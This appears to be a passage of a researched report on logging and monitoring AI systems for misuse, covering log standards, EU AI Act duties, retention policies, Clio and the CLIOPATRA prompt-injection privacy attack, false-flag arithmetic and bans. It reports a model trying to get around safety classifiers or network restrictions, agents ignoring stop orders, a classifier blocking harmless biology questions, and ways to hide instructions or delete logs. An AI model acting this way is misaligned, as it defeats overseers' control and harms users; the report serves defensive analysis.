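The draft does ask for a hash of each input, which is a short code calculated from the text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. If the plumber still had the original quote, the agency could use the hash to confirm that its agent had read that file. A monitor could also use hashes to find identical prompts sent from different accounts. It couldn't use them to find the variations of one prompt that hundreds of accounts sent in the campaigns to copy Claude, because each variation has its own hash.

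OpenTelemetry also leaves out message text unless the operator switches it on, and its documentation includes a warning that messages are likely to contain personal information. With the default settings, the agency would know which agents had run, when, on which model and how much text they had processed, but not what they had read or written. The data source field might identify the mailbox where the quotes arrived, but not necessarily the third quote.

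These agent conventions have no field for the permissions in force or for the end user, so a builder has to add the user's identifier separately. They have separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that responded, which is useful when a relay or other intermediary might have substituted a cheaper model.

The conventions may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and that, as of 21 August, they were still marked as under development and had no official release.

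ATLAS covers an agent's work better than OWASP's metadata list, which leaves out tool calls, although OWASP has separate chapters on agents and their tools. ATLAS also suggests that logging may deter attackers who want to stay hidden. Neither list includes the outcome in outside systems, so an operator who followed them exactly might know that the agent tried to send the contact sheet but not whether it arrived.

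### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes logging a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. General chatbots and coding agents usually fall outside this category, as the letting agency's assistant probably would. The main duties are in three articles:

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
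- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control.
- **Article 26** requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to keep the logs under its own control.

Both must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Data protection law is the most likely reason for an exception.

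Keeping records for six months would be long enough for an incident like the Medicare portal access, which Services Australia learned about after 84 days. A 30-day limit, like the one OpenAI applies by default to customers' abuse-monitoring logs, would be too short. But six months would cover less than half of the period in which the Iranian campaign's invented journalists published articles.

The EU AI Act specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Its logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act specifies the purpose of the logs but not their fields.

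The EU AI Act also requires some interpretation. Deployers must monitor the system's operation using the provider's instructions, and Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. These duties focus on the system's performance and its risks to health, safety and people's rights. They don't require anyone to compare activity across accounts or look for a harmful task split over many requests.

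None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

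The standards that should fill in the details aren't finished either. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026, while a European standard on the same subject, also meant to support Article 12, had only just gone out for comment. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue gives publication dates of 30 May 2027 for the European standard (*prEN 18229-1*) and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2025). If both come out on time, companies will have about six months to adapt their logs before the first deadline.

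### Protecting the log from changes

An agent that can run commands on a machine, or an attacker who hijacks the agent, may be able to edit the logs stored there. Harvard's *Best Practices* warns that attackers routinely delete local logs to hide their activity. The Singapore government's *Logging and Monitoring* includes a control for storing logs in a different system from the one that produced them, and sending them there as soon as possible after each event. An intruder then has to break into the second system to delete logs already sent there.

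The operator can also sign each record with a secret key. If somebody changes the record afterwards, the signature no longer matches. This exposes changes by an administrator or by the agent itself only if neither of them can use the key, although the newsletter article *Can You Prove Your Log Wasn't Edited?* claims that it exposes any later change, including theirs. Separate signatures also don't reveal that somebody has deleted a whole record. An intruder could remove the 10:02:40 entry from the letting agency's log and leave eight records with valid signatures.

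A hash chain makes such a deletion visible by including the previous record's hash in the calculation of the next:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. If the sixth record disappears, the seventh no longer produces the hash stored with it. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every hash after the deletion, or cut off the end of the chain. The operator can prevent this by regularly sending the latest hash to another system, where that person can't change it.

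These methods protect a record only after the system has written it. An agent that reports its own actions may leave some out, and signing the incomplete record would only make it seem more reliable. A gateway between the agent and its tools is a better source because it records each call that passes through it, whatever the agent reports.

Protection can also conflict with deletion. *Statement 38* expects agencies to ensure that an authorised user can completely delete any data given to the model or generated by it. This is impossible if the text is in a log that nobody can alter. An agency could instead keep the text in ordinary storage and put only its hash in the chain. After a deletion, the chain would still show that a record had existed. (A hash of something very short can give the content away. Anyone could find a four-digit door code by hashing all 10,000 possibilities.)

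### Gaps between vendors

If the letting agency had bought its main agent from one company and the document reader from another, the investigator would have had to join two logs. The consultancy iason's summary of the NIST report lists fragmented logging across distributed systems as one of the difficulties.

Sometimes only the field names differ. A forum post, *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, notes that the AI toolkit from the software company Vercel stored prompts under "ai.prompt.messages", while OpenTelemetry calls the same field "gen_ai.input.messages". Outside analysis tools couldn't extract the prompts without an adapter. Two products that follow OpenTelemetry may also differ, because the project tells existing software to keep using the older version of the conventions by default.

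An adapter can rename a field but can't supply information that nobody recorded. Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing logs, requires the same conversation identifier on every record in a conversation. OpenTelemetry asks software to include this identifier when it is readily available, and developers who manage the conversation history themselves "may" add it. If the document reader's vendor leaves out the identifier, the tool's steps will look like a separate, unexplained task.

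Inaccurate clocks can make events appear in the wrong order. The agency's child agent opened the quote 21 seconds before the main agent sent the email. If the child's clock ran 30 seconds fast, the email would seem to have gone out before the child opened the quote, and an investigator might rule out the quote as a cause. A recorded link between the two agents would help by showing that the main agent received the child's summary before writing the email.

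The provider's name can be wrong too. Many companies let customers reach their models through an interface copied from OpenAI's, so a logging tool may record "openai" when another company's model gave the answer. OpenTelemetry acknowledges this and suggests checking the model names and the server's address.

### What full records cost to store

An agent's log can grow much faster than the agent's work. The model rereads the whole history before each step, so a tool that saves the full input every time stores the same text again and again. Suppose a run has 100 steps and each adds 2,000 characters, or about 2 kilobytes. Storing each step once takes 200 kilobytes. Storing the whole history at every step takes

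2 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10,100 kilobytes,

about fifty times as much. If a company has a million such runs a day and keeps the records for 180 days, it needs 36 terabytes with the first method and about 1,800 with the second. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, that would be about $720 or $36,000 a month.

Reading the records can cost far more than keeping them. At the same assumed price, storing the 50 petabytes of old data that OpenAI is searching would cost about $1 million a month, roughly what the company spends on two days of the search. Better records would reduce some of the search cost, because an investigator who can select every run that contacted an outside system doesn't need an AI model to read all the others.

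Some ways of saving space destroy evidence. OpenTelemetry lets monitoring tools shorten long messages, but an attacker could put a hidden instruction after the cutoff. OpenTelemetry also recommends against recording the definitions of an agent's tools by default, because they can be large. But the model reads these definitions, so an attacker who can edit one can hide an instruction there. An operator could store each version of a definition once and record its hash with every run, which would take very little space.

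For contextual monitoring, keeping only a random sample is the riskiest way to save space. If the provider in the example of the five requests had kept a random 10% of all requests, it would have had a one in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵) of keeping all five and about an 8% chance of keeping at least two. Keeping every request from a random 10% of accounts would take roughly the same space and preserve the whole sequence for those accounts, but the provider would have no record of nine out of ten attackers.

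## How can context be kept without exposing users' private conversations?

A provider can store scores or summaries instead of conversations, delete the text sooner, limit who can read it, or leave it with the customer. All of these protect users, but they make slow misuse harder to detect, because it shows up only in a long history.

Data protection law favours short conversation histories. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. With contextual monitoring, it is hard to judge which data is necessary, because the requests in a decomposition attack look unimportant when they arrive.

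### Logging without the text

OWASP's draft chapter on monitoring requires software to mask personal details, passwords and company secrets before logging, and to leave prompts and answers out of the log by default. Similarly, the software company GitLab's *LLM logging* guide tells developers working on its AI features not to log users' inputs or complete prompts without explicit permission.

Masking can also destroy evidence. A stolen password that appears in requests from two accounts links them, but software removes that link if it replaces both copies with the word "password". Replacing the password with a hash made with a secret key would preserve the link. OWASP's *2. Input threats* similarly suggests that AI agents' logs could hold hashed or summarised details of each tool call.

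### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. The system, which *Clio* (2024) introduced, works in five main steps:

1. **Extract.** A small language model reads each conversation and describes its main features, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, phone numbers and other identifying details.
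2. **Cluster.** Another model turns the descriptions into embeddings, and an algorithm groups the similar ones.
3. **Suppress.** Clio discards groups with too few conversations or users. The minimum might be 50 conversations.
4. **Summarise.** A larger model reads a random sample of descriptions from each group, along with some from other groups for contrast. It then writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
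5. **Audit.** A model rates the privacy of each summary from 1 (worst) to 5, and Clio removes any that score 1 or 2.

An analyst might learn that many people ask for help with cover letters, but wouldn't see anyone's letter.

Clio is better suited to finding large campaigns than individual attackers. If hundreds of accounts send versions of the same prompt, their conversations may form a group of their own. One person's conversations probably won't, even if that person plans an attack over ten of them, because the privacy rule that hides rare cases, such as a user with a rare illness, also applies to them.

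*Clio* acknowledges two remaining risks. A summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any member, and personal details could get past several safeguards if these tend to miss the same details. For example, if three safeguards each miss 10% of private details, 0.1% get past all three when the failures are independent, but 10% do when all three miss the same ones.

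### What CLIOPATRA extracted

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an attacker could make Clio's safeguards fail together. It used a local copy of Clio, with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and 100 invented medical conversations as targets.

The attacker in the test knew the age, gender and one symptom of the person in the target conversation, and wanted to find out that person's illness. The attacker could read the finished summaries and add conversations containing prompt injections aimed at the models inside Clio. Adding conversations undermines the minimum group size, which protects people only if the other conversations in their group come from unrelated users.

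Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio with four families of models. The first column of results in the table includes guesses the attacker made when the summaries didn't help. The other two columns come from a more cautious attack that answered only when it found an answer in a summary.

| Models running Clio | Illness correct, best attack | Cautious attack gave an answer | Cautious answers correct |
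|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98% |

For comparison, a language model that saw only the age, gender and symptom guessed the illness correctly 22% of the time.

The paper's headline result, that the attack works with nearly perfect precision in up to 65% of cases, comes from tests with Qwen. The figure was 17% with Claude, the model Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for. That is still a serious leak, because the attacker could trust every answer the cautious attack gave.

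The attack worked less often on larger collections of conversations. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Clio ran on Claude models, the cautious attack revealed the illness in 26% of cases with 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Clio is designed for millions of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might then have to plant a huge number of conversations, but note that malicious users already send Claude requests on that scale. The campaigns to copy Claude were that large, but few people would make the same effort to learn one stranger's diagnosis.

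The audit step did not help. Annamalai and colleagues left it out of the main attack and tested it separately on 163 summaries that revealed an illness. The audit rated none of them 2 or below and gave the top score to more than half, partly because they contained no names. Clio's instructions focus on details such as names and addresses. A summary that mentions a kidney infection normally identifies nobody, but it becomes a leak when a reader already knows enough to recognise the person.

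In a second test, the attacker recovered 56 of 100 API keys, which are passwords that software uses to access a service. But each target conversation included a request for the model to reproduce the key exactly, which may have helped the key survive the first step.

Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the overall risk. It told Annamalai and colleagues that it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access to Clio. But in August 2026 it announced a pilot that let outside researchers study Claude's usage data through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published the resulting summaries. Anthropic reported that outside testers hired to attack the system were "unable to reidentify any users". Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider that researchers, or people they know, might plant conversations.

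### Adding noise to the summaries

Annamalai and colleagues favour differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single conversation can change the output much. A system M has this property if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible outputs S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 1, adding one conversation can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance for failure, δ.

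They tested URANIA, a Clio-like system that uses this method. With Claude models, the cautious attack's answers fell from 100% correct to 65% when ε was 50, and to 48% when ε was 25. The noise sometimes put an unrelated illness in the summary, so the attacker could no longer trust it.

Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that these settings are far too weak for real use. At ε = 25, the formula allows one conversation to make an output up to 72 billion times as likely, so the noise produced the improvement in practice, without a meaningful guarantee. URANIA's summaries also covered fewer topics. The guarantee applies to a single conversation, so someone with many conversations gets less protection.

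Stronger privacy settings would protect people better but make the summaries less useful for security. If no single conversation can noticeably change a summary, analysts can't use it to find a single dangerous conversation.

### What each way of keeping less gives up

| What the provider does | What becomes difficult or impossible |
|---|---|
| Keeps scores and deletes the text | Rereading early requests in light of later ones, or checking whether an alarm was false |
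| Keeps only summaries of large groups | Finding one person with an unusual plan |
| Deletes ordinary text after 30 days but keeps flagged text longer | Connecting requests that are further apart, if the early ones looked harmless |
| Lets staff read only flagged text | Discovering misuse that the automated system doesn't recognise |
| Leaves the text with the customer | Checking the evidence itself, or comparing one customer's requests with another's |

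If a provider had kept only the suspicion scores for the five requests to the coding assistant, it could still add them up and raise an alarm. But it couldn't tell that the requests formed the steps of a data theft, and an honest administrator would have trouble proving that they were part of an authorised test.

If the provider kept text for 30 days, it could see all five requests when they arrived in one afternoon. If the sender waited twelve days between requests, the provider would never hold more than three at once. Keeping flagged text for longer would help only if one of the early requests had triggered a flag.

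A company can limit what staff can read without limiting what an automated monitor checks. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees can't read retained business conversations by default for the models that require retention. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in specific circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log the reviewers can't change records each access. This makes casual snooping harder, but reviewers rarely see what the monitor missed, as with Anthropic's monitoring of computer use.

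### How long the providers keep conversations

Anthropic's rules depend on the product. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers consumer plans, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers business products, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets stricter rules for its most capable models. OpenAI publishes its rules for the API, the interface that businesses use to connect their own software to its models. In November 2026, the main periods were:

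| Service | Usual period for prompts and answers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
| Anthropic API, most models | Up to 30 days | Zero data retention by agreement |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, from version 5 | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for some customers using Fable |
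| OpenAI API, abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | Zero data retention for approved customers |

Both companies may keep data longer when the law requires it. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation as breaking its rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI can also keep data beyond 30 days when reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

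Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps an uploaded image for manual review if its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material. US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for specific models after giving written notice. Under one arrangement, it stores the customer's content in encrypted form, and nobody reviews it unless the law requires a review. Under another, called Safety Retention, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and let employees read it. OpenAI uses Safety Retention only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

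Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models in June 2026. It gave the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. A monitor can recognise such an attack only by comparing requests. The example supports keeping some history, but doesn't justify 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic speaks only of "a meaningful period of time". Thirty days would be long enough to connect GTG-1002's sessions, but far too short for the Iranian campaign.

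### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as possible evidence. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, although most of them had nothing to do with the case. It did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

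OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the judge approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved and continue preserving chats from accounts the publishers had identified. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

A court order in a copyright case suspended a policy of deleting text after 30 days, which people who relied on the policy could not have known would happen. The order had nothing to do with misuse monitoring, but it shows why a promise to delete text protects users less than not storing it.

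### Leaving the text with the customer

Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to monitor business customers' histories without keeping the text themselves. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November 2026. Customers still have to keep 30 days of prompts and answers from Fable and Mythos, but they can store them in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. If it finds something, the customer and Anthropic get an alert, but Anthropic can't open the related conversations.

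The alert contains no prompts or answers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The customer's security team has to look up the text in its own storage and decide what to do, so the customer needs staff who can do this. That suits a bank, whose staff are already cleared to read confidential files. It is less reassuring if the customer is the attackers' front company, because the alert would warn them that the monitor had flagged something. Anthropic could still block the account, but it couldn't read the evidence first.

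OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and a customer wanting to appeal can choose to share more. Both systems make it harder to investigate misuse spread across several customers, because the text stays in separate stores and the provider's investigators can't read it together.

OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which keeps prompts and answers encrypted inside isolated hardware while the model works on them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that a small group of customers began a pilot in November. Any monitor that reads the text would presumably have to run inside the same hardware, and OpenAI's staff could act only on the monitor's output.

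These systems may not feel more private to an employee. The AI company does not hold the conversations, but they are in the employer's cloud account, and the employer's security team handles the alerts. Someone who asks a work chatbot about depression may worry more about the employer than about Anthropic.

### The arguments for and against monitoring

The case for monitoring is strongest when it protects the customer as well as outsiders. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes attackers who used credentials stolen from its business customers. Each of their requests could look like the customer's own, so a provider that discarded everything immediately would have little chance of noticing the theft. The customer would then pay for the attackers' use and might be blamed for it. Monitoring can also reveal an agent that keeps working after its user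 has told it to stop.

One objection to keeping context is that a provider has to store many innocent people's conversations to find a few attackers. Stored text can leak through a break-in, a dishonest employee or a lawsuit. Longer histories are riskier because ordinary messages can reveal private facts when someone reads them together. A woman might ask one day about nausea, a week later about clinics in another state, and then about how to clear her search history. Together, these questions suggest a pregnancy, even though she never mentioned one. A monitor that can connect the steps of an attack can also make this kind of inference.

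Some people will therefore avoid asking about lawful subjects, which might include HIV tests, drug use, immigration rules or how to leave a violent partner. Providers can't easily measure this effect, because they have no record of questions people decide not to send. Professionals may also hold back because they must protect other people's secrets. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) warned them to consider Anthropic's 30-day rule before giving Fable 5 sensitive documents.

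Large businesses have had some success changing these rules. Anthropic designed its new system with more than 100 customers, including major banks. Its June policy did not affect people with consumer plans, because Anthropic was already keeping their conversations. Consumers can delete their chats but don't get their own storage or encryption keys, even though their chats may be more likely than a bank's to include questions about an illness.

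False alarms make things harder for people with sensitive questions. Someone who thinks an ex-partner is tracking her phone may ask how stalking apps hide themselves, which a stalker would also want to know. If Anthropic's classifiers flag her chat, deleting it may not erase the text, because the company can keep flagged text for up to two years. Anthropic could reduce the harm by deleting the text as soon as a reviewer decides she has done nothing wrong, but its published retention rules don't promise this.

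## What happens after a flag, and how many flags are false?

Most flags on a large service are false, even if its monitor is rarely wrong, because harmful conversations are rare. The provider's response, from a second check to a call to the police, will therefore often affect people who have done nothing wrong.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Take a chatbot that handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 80 of the harmful conversations, and it also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 10,000. Its precision is

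80 / (80 + 10,000) ≈ 0.8%.

A reviewer would read about 125 false flags for every correct one. Better recall would barely help, because a monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations would still be right in only 1% of its flags. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 125,000.

Many of the monitors in earlier sections are much further from that. At DeepContext's false positive rate of 3.5%, a monitor on the chatbot would raise 350,000 false flags a day.

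A second check can help a great deal. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, 72 correct flags and about 100 false ones remain, and precision rises to

72 / (72 + 100) ≈ 42%.

In return, the service misses eight more harmful conversations.

This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, so the second is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation that the first flagged than any other harmless conversation. In practice, many of the 10,000 false flags would come from novelists, nurses and security testers, whose conversations can look like misuse to any reader. If the second check kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain, and precision would be only 3.5%. Two checks are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence, such as when one reads the conversation and the other looks at the account's history.

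### Cheap checks first, people last

Providers therefore review in stages, with a cheap check on everything, a costlier one on a few cases, and people at the end. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a system for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks:

1. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns one of these subjects.
2. If it does, a slower reasoning model works out which kind of threat, if any, the answer falls under, and blocks high-risk answers.
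3. An account that reaches a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a manual one.

For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal calculations as the model writes, much like Anthropic's linear probe. If the classifier finds a suspicious pattern, the answer pauses while a separate check decides whether the text is harmful. A false flag at this point only makes the user wait briefly.

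Later stages receive only what the first stage flags, so the first stage has to miss very little, even if it flags far too much. One way to do this is to flag by subject alone.

The savings are largest for human review. At ten minutes each, the 10,080 flags in the example would take 210 people a full working day to review, while the 172 left after the second check would take about four people. Users also wait less. For instance, Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor noticeably delays only about 1% of requests.

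A provider also has to decide what happens while reviewers are still unsure. When a monitor finds that one of OpenAI's own agents has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule is sensible for a company's own experiments, where a false alarm mainly delays work. It would be harsher on a paying customer, who could lose access just because the reviewers were busy.

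### Language models as assistants in triage

Security operations centres, the teams that watch organisations' networks for attacks, have faced this problem for years. They can receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites one study in which nearly 99% of alerts were false, and industry reports that put the share at 40 to 45%. The 99% comes from a qualitative study of analysts' views, so it may be closer to an impression than a count. These percentages are the share of alerts that were false, not the share of harmless events that caused an alert.

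CORTEX uses several AI agents to investigate each alert. One classifies the alert, for example as an unusual login. Others look up the user's record and recent activity, and a final agent weighs the evidence and writes a report. If any investigation turns up a reason to act, the system escalates the alert.

Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX with a single agent that had the same tools:

| | Single agent | CORTEX |
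|---|---|---|
| F1 score for alerts that need action | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Reported false-positive rate | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Median time per alert | 45 seconds | 152 seconds |
| Tokens per alert | 4,152 | 23,600 |

The F1 score improves substantially, but the false-positive rate is hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues say they calculated it from alerts that the system judged to need no action. Read literally, that would measure missed incidents rather than false alarms. Recall would help settle the question, but their main results don't include it. Four of the seven researchers work for Fluency Security, a vendor.

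Evidence from working systems is scarce. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 49 sources on language models in fraud detection, content moderation and related security problems. None of the 18 sources on fraud reported how much time or money each decision took, or tested calibration (for example, whether 80% of the cases that a model rates as 80% likely to be fraud are fraud). The sources on moderation contained more evidence. In a live test on a streaming platform, a small model trained with the help of a larger one reduced views of unwanted streams by 6 to 8%. Gabani acknowledges searching harder for evidence on moderation, which may explain part of the difference.

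Gabani concludes that the most defensible design for now uses fast conventional models for routine decisions, and language models for harder cases, explanations and investigations. But a language model's well-written summary could make a reviewer more accurate or just more likely to agree with the model. Gabani lists a controlled experiment to test this among the studies the field still needs.

### Responses, from mild to severe

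| Response | What the provider does | What a false flag can cost the user |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Checks the account more closely | Some privacy |
| Ask for verification | Requests proof of identity or permission | Time and personal documents |
| Limit a capability | Refuses more requests on one subject | Help with lawful work |
| Block | Refuses an answer or stops a session | An unfinished task |
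| Suspend or ban | Closes the account | Access to a tool they may need for work |
| Notify | Tells a victim, another company or the police | An investigation that the provider can't call off |

How severe the response should be depends on the possible harm and on how likely the flag is to be correct. At a precision of 0.8%, a provider might reasonably watch every flagged account for a while, but banning them all would remove about 125 innocent people for each attacker, assuming each conversation came from a different account. Even at a precision of 42%, most of the people it banned would be innocent.

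OpenAI's options for Astra cover most of this range. OpenAI can monitor an account more closely, block more of its requests, or invite the user to apply for verified access. It can also remove advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. For accounts it considers higher risk, it can make the model refuse most cybersecurity requests that have both lawful and harmful uses. OpenAI concedes that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool".

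A mild response to a flag can still be unfair if the user doesn't know about it. An honest user who gets a worse answer without explanation may blame the model, and has no reason to appeal. However, secrecy also makes it harder for attackers to learn what triggers the monitor. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

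### When to call the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that the reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria and no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. DW reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police.

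The monitor and the reviewers who banned the account both worked as intended here. The failure was in deciding whom to tell. But one case can't show where the threshold should be, because O'Leary doesn't say how many users had similar conversations and never hurt anyone. Looser criteria will also send the police to more of those people.

The ban didn't keep the user off ChatGPT, either. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it discovered this user's second account only after the attacker's name became public. After banning someone, a provider can't track what they do next unless it can link their new account to the old one.

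Companies also notify one another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp started an investigation into a Cambodian scam network. OpenAI later shared further signs of the network with industry partners and the authorities.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

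That is far more than in earlier periods. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition of *System Trust and Reporting* reports 1.45 million for the second half of 2025.

Misuse may have grown less than the eightfold rise in six months suggests. The 2025 editions list only breaches of the usage policy as grounds for action, while those from 2026 add breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions, so Anthropic may now be counting more kinds of ban. Networks of fraudulent accounts also inflate the total, since one proxy service can run 20,000 accounts.

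The number of bans Anthropic overturned was about 11% of the number of appeals it received, up from 4% in late 2024. Appeals amounted to only 3.5% of bans, so this figure doesn't show what share of all bans were wrong. If people who didn't appeal were as likely to be innocent as those who did, Anthropic would have banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. The real number is probably much lower, because a scammer with a thousand accounts has little reason to appeal. But some honest people don't appeal either, and Anthropic may wrongly reject some appeals.

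A user banned by Anthropic has to log in to the banned account and fill out a form to appeal, according to the company's support page. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support service. It "may" notify users of the details and reasons for its decision, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). A user who doesn't know which conversation led to a ban will find it hard to explain that conversation.

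OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, but gives no totals for bans or appeals. Anthropic sent the center 15,079 reports in the same period. The difference may come from the number of users, how many of them upload images, or how well each company detects abuse, so it is weak evidence of which service has the bigger problem.

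It is hard to judge from existing research how well appeals work. Gabani looked for studies of how companies design appeals against decisions made with language models, or how those appeals turn out, and found none.

### Why published rates do not compare

Error rates depend on what the researchers count. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent:

| What the researchers count | Share with at least one false flag |
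|---|---|
| Messages | 0.1% |
| Conversations of 20 messages | 2% |
| Accounts with 1,000 messages | 63% |

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long task can include hundreds of them, so the share of tasks affected could be much higher.

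Threat reports often count campaigns instead. OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to Nimmo (2025). One network might have a few accounts or thousands, so this number can't be compared with Anthropic's count of bans.

Even official statistics need careful reading. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company counts two actions when it removes a piece of content and also closes the account, and that it reports warnings as suspensions of service. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, from May to December 2025. More detailed figures may follow for ChatGPT, which the European Commission placed under the Act's strictest rules on 31 August 2026, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's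 DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

The choice of harmless examples can matter even more than the unit. Anthropic's cheaper classifier flagged 0.05% of requests in its trial on real traffic. In June 2026, a tester who publishes as seconds0 put 120 harmless academic questions to Claude Fable 5, and its safety classifier blocked 43 (36%). It blocked all the high-school biology questions and none of those on mathematics or philosophy. The test was small and used a different model and classifier from the trial. But even a single classifier could produce percentages this far apart, because most people's requests have nothing to do with biology.

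OpenAI likewise warns that error rates in its tests of Astra don't represent those in average traffic, because it built the tests from cases that its earlier models had handled badly.

### People whose lawful work resembles misuse

An average false-positive rate also doesn't show who gets the false flags. CORTEX has a "benign positive" category for behaviour that is suspicious but expected, such as an authorised security test. In these cases, the monitor identifies the behaviour correctly, so a more accurate description wouldn't remove the flag.

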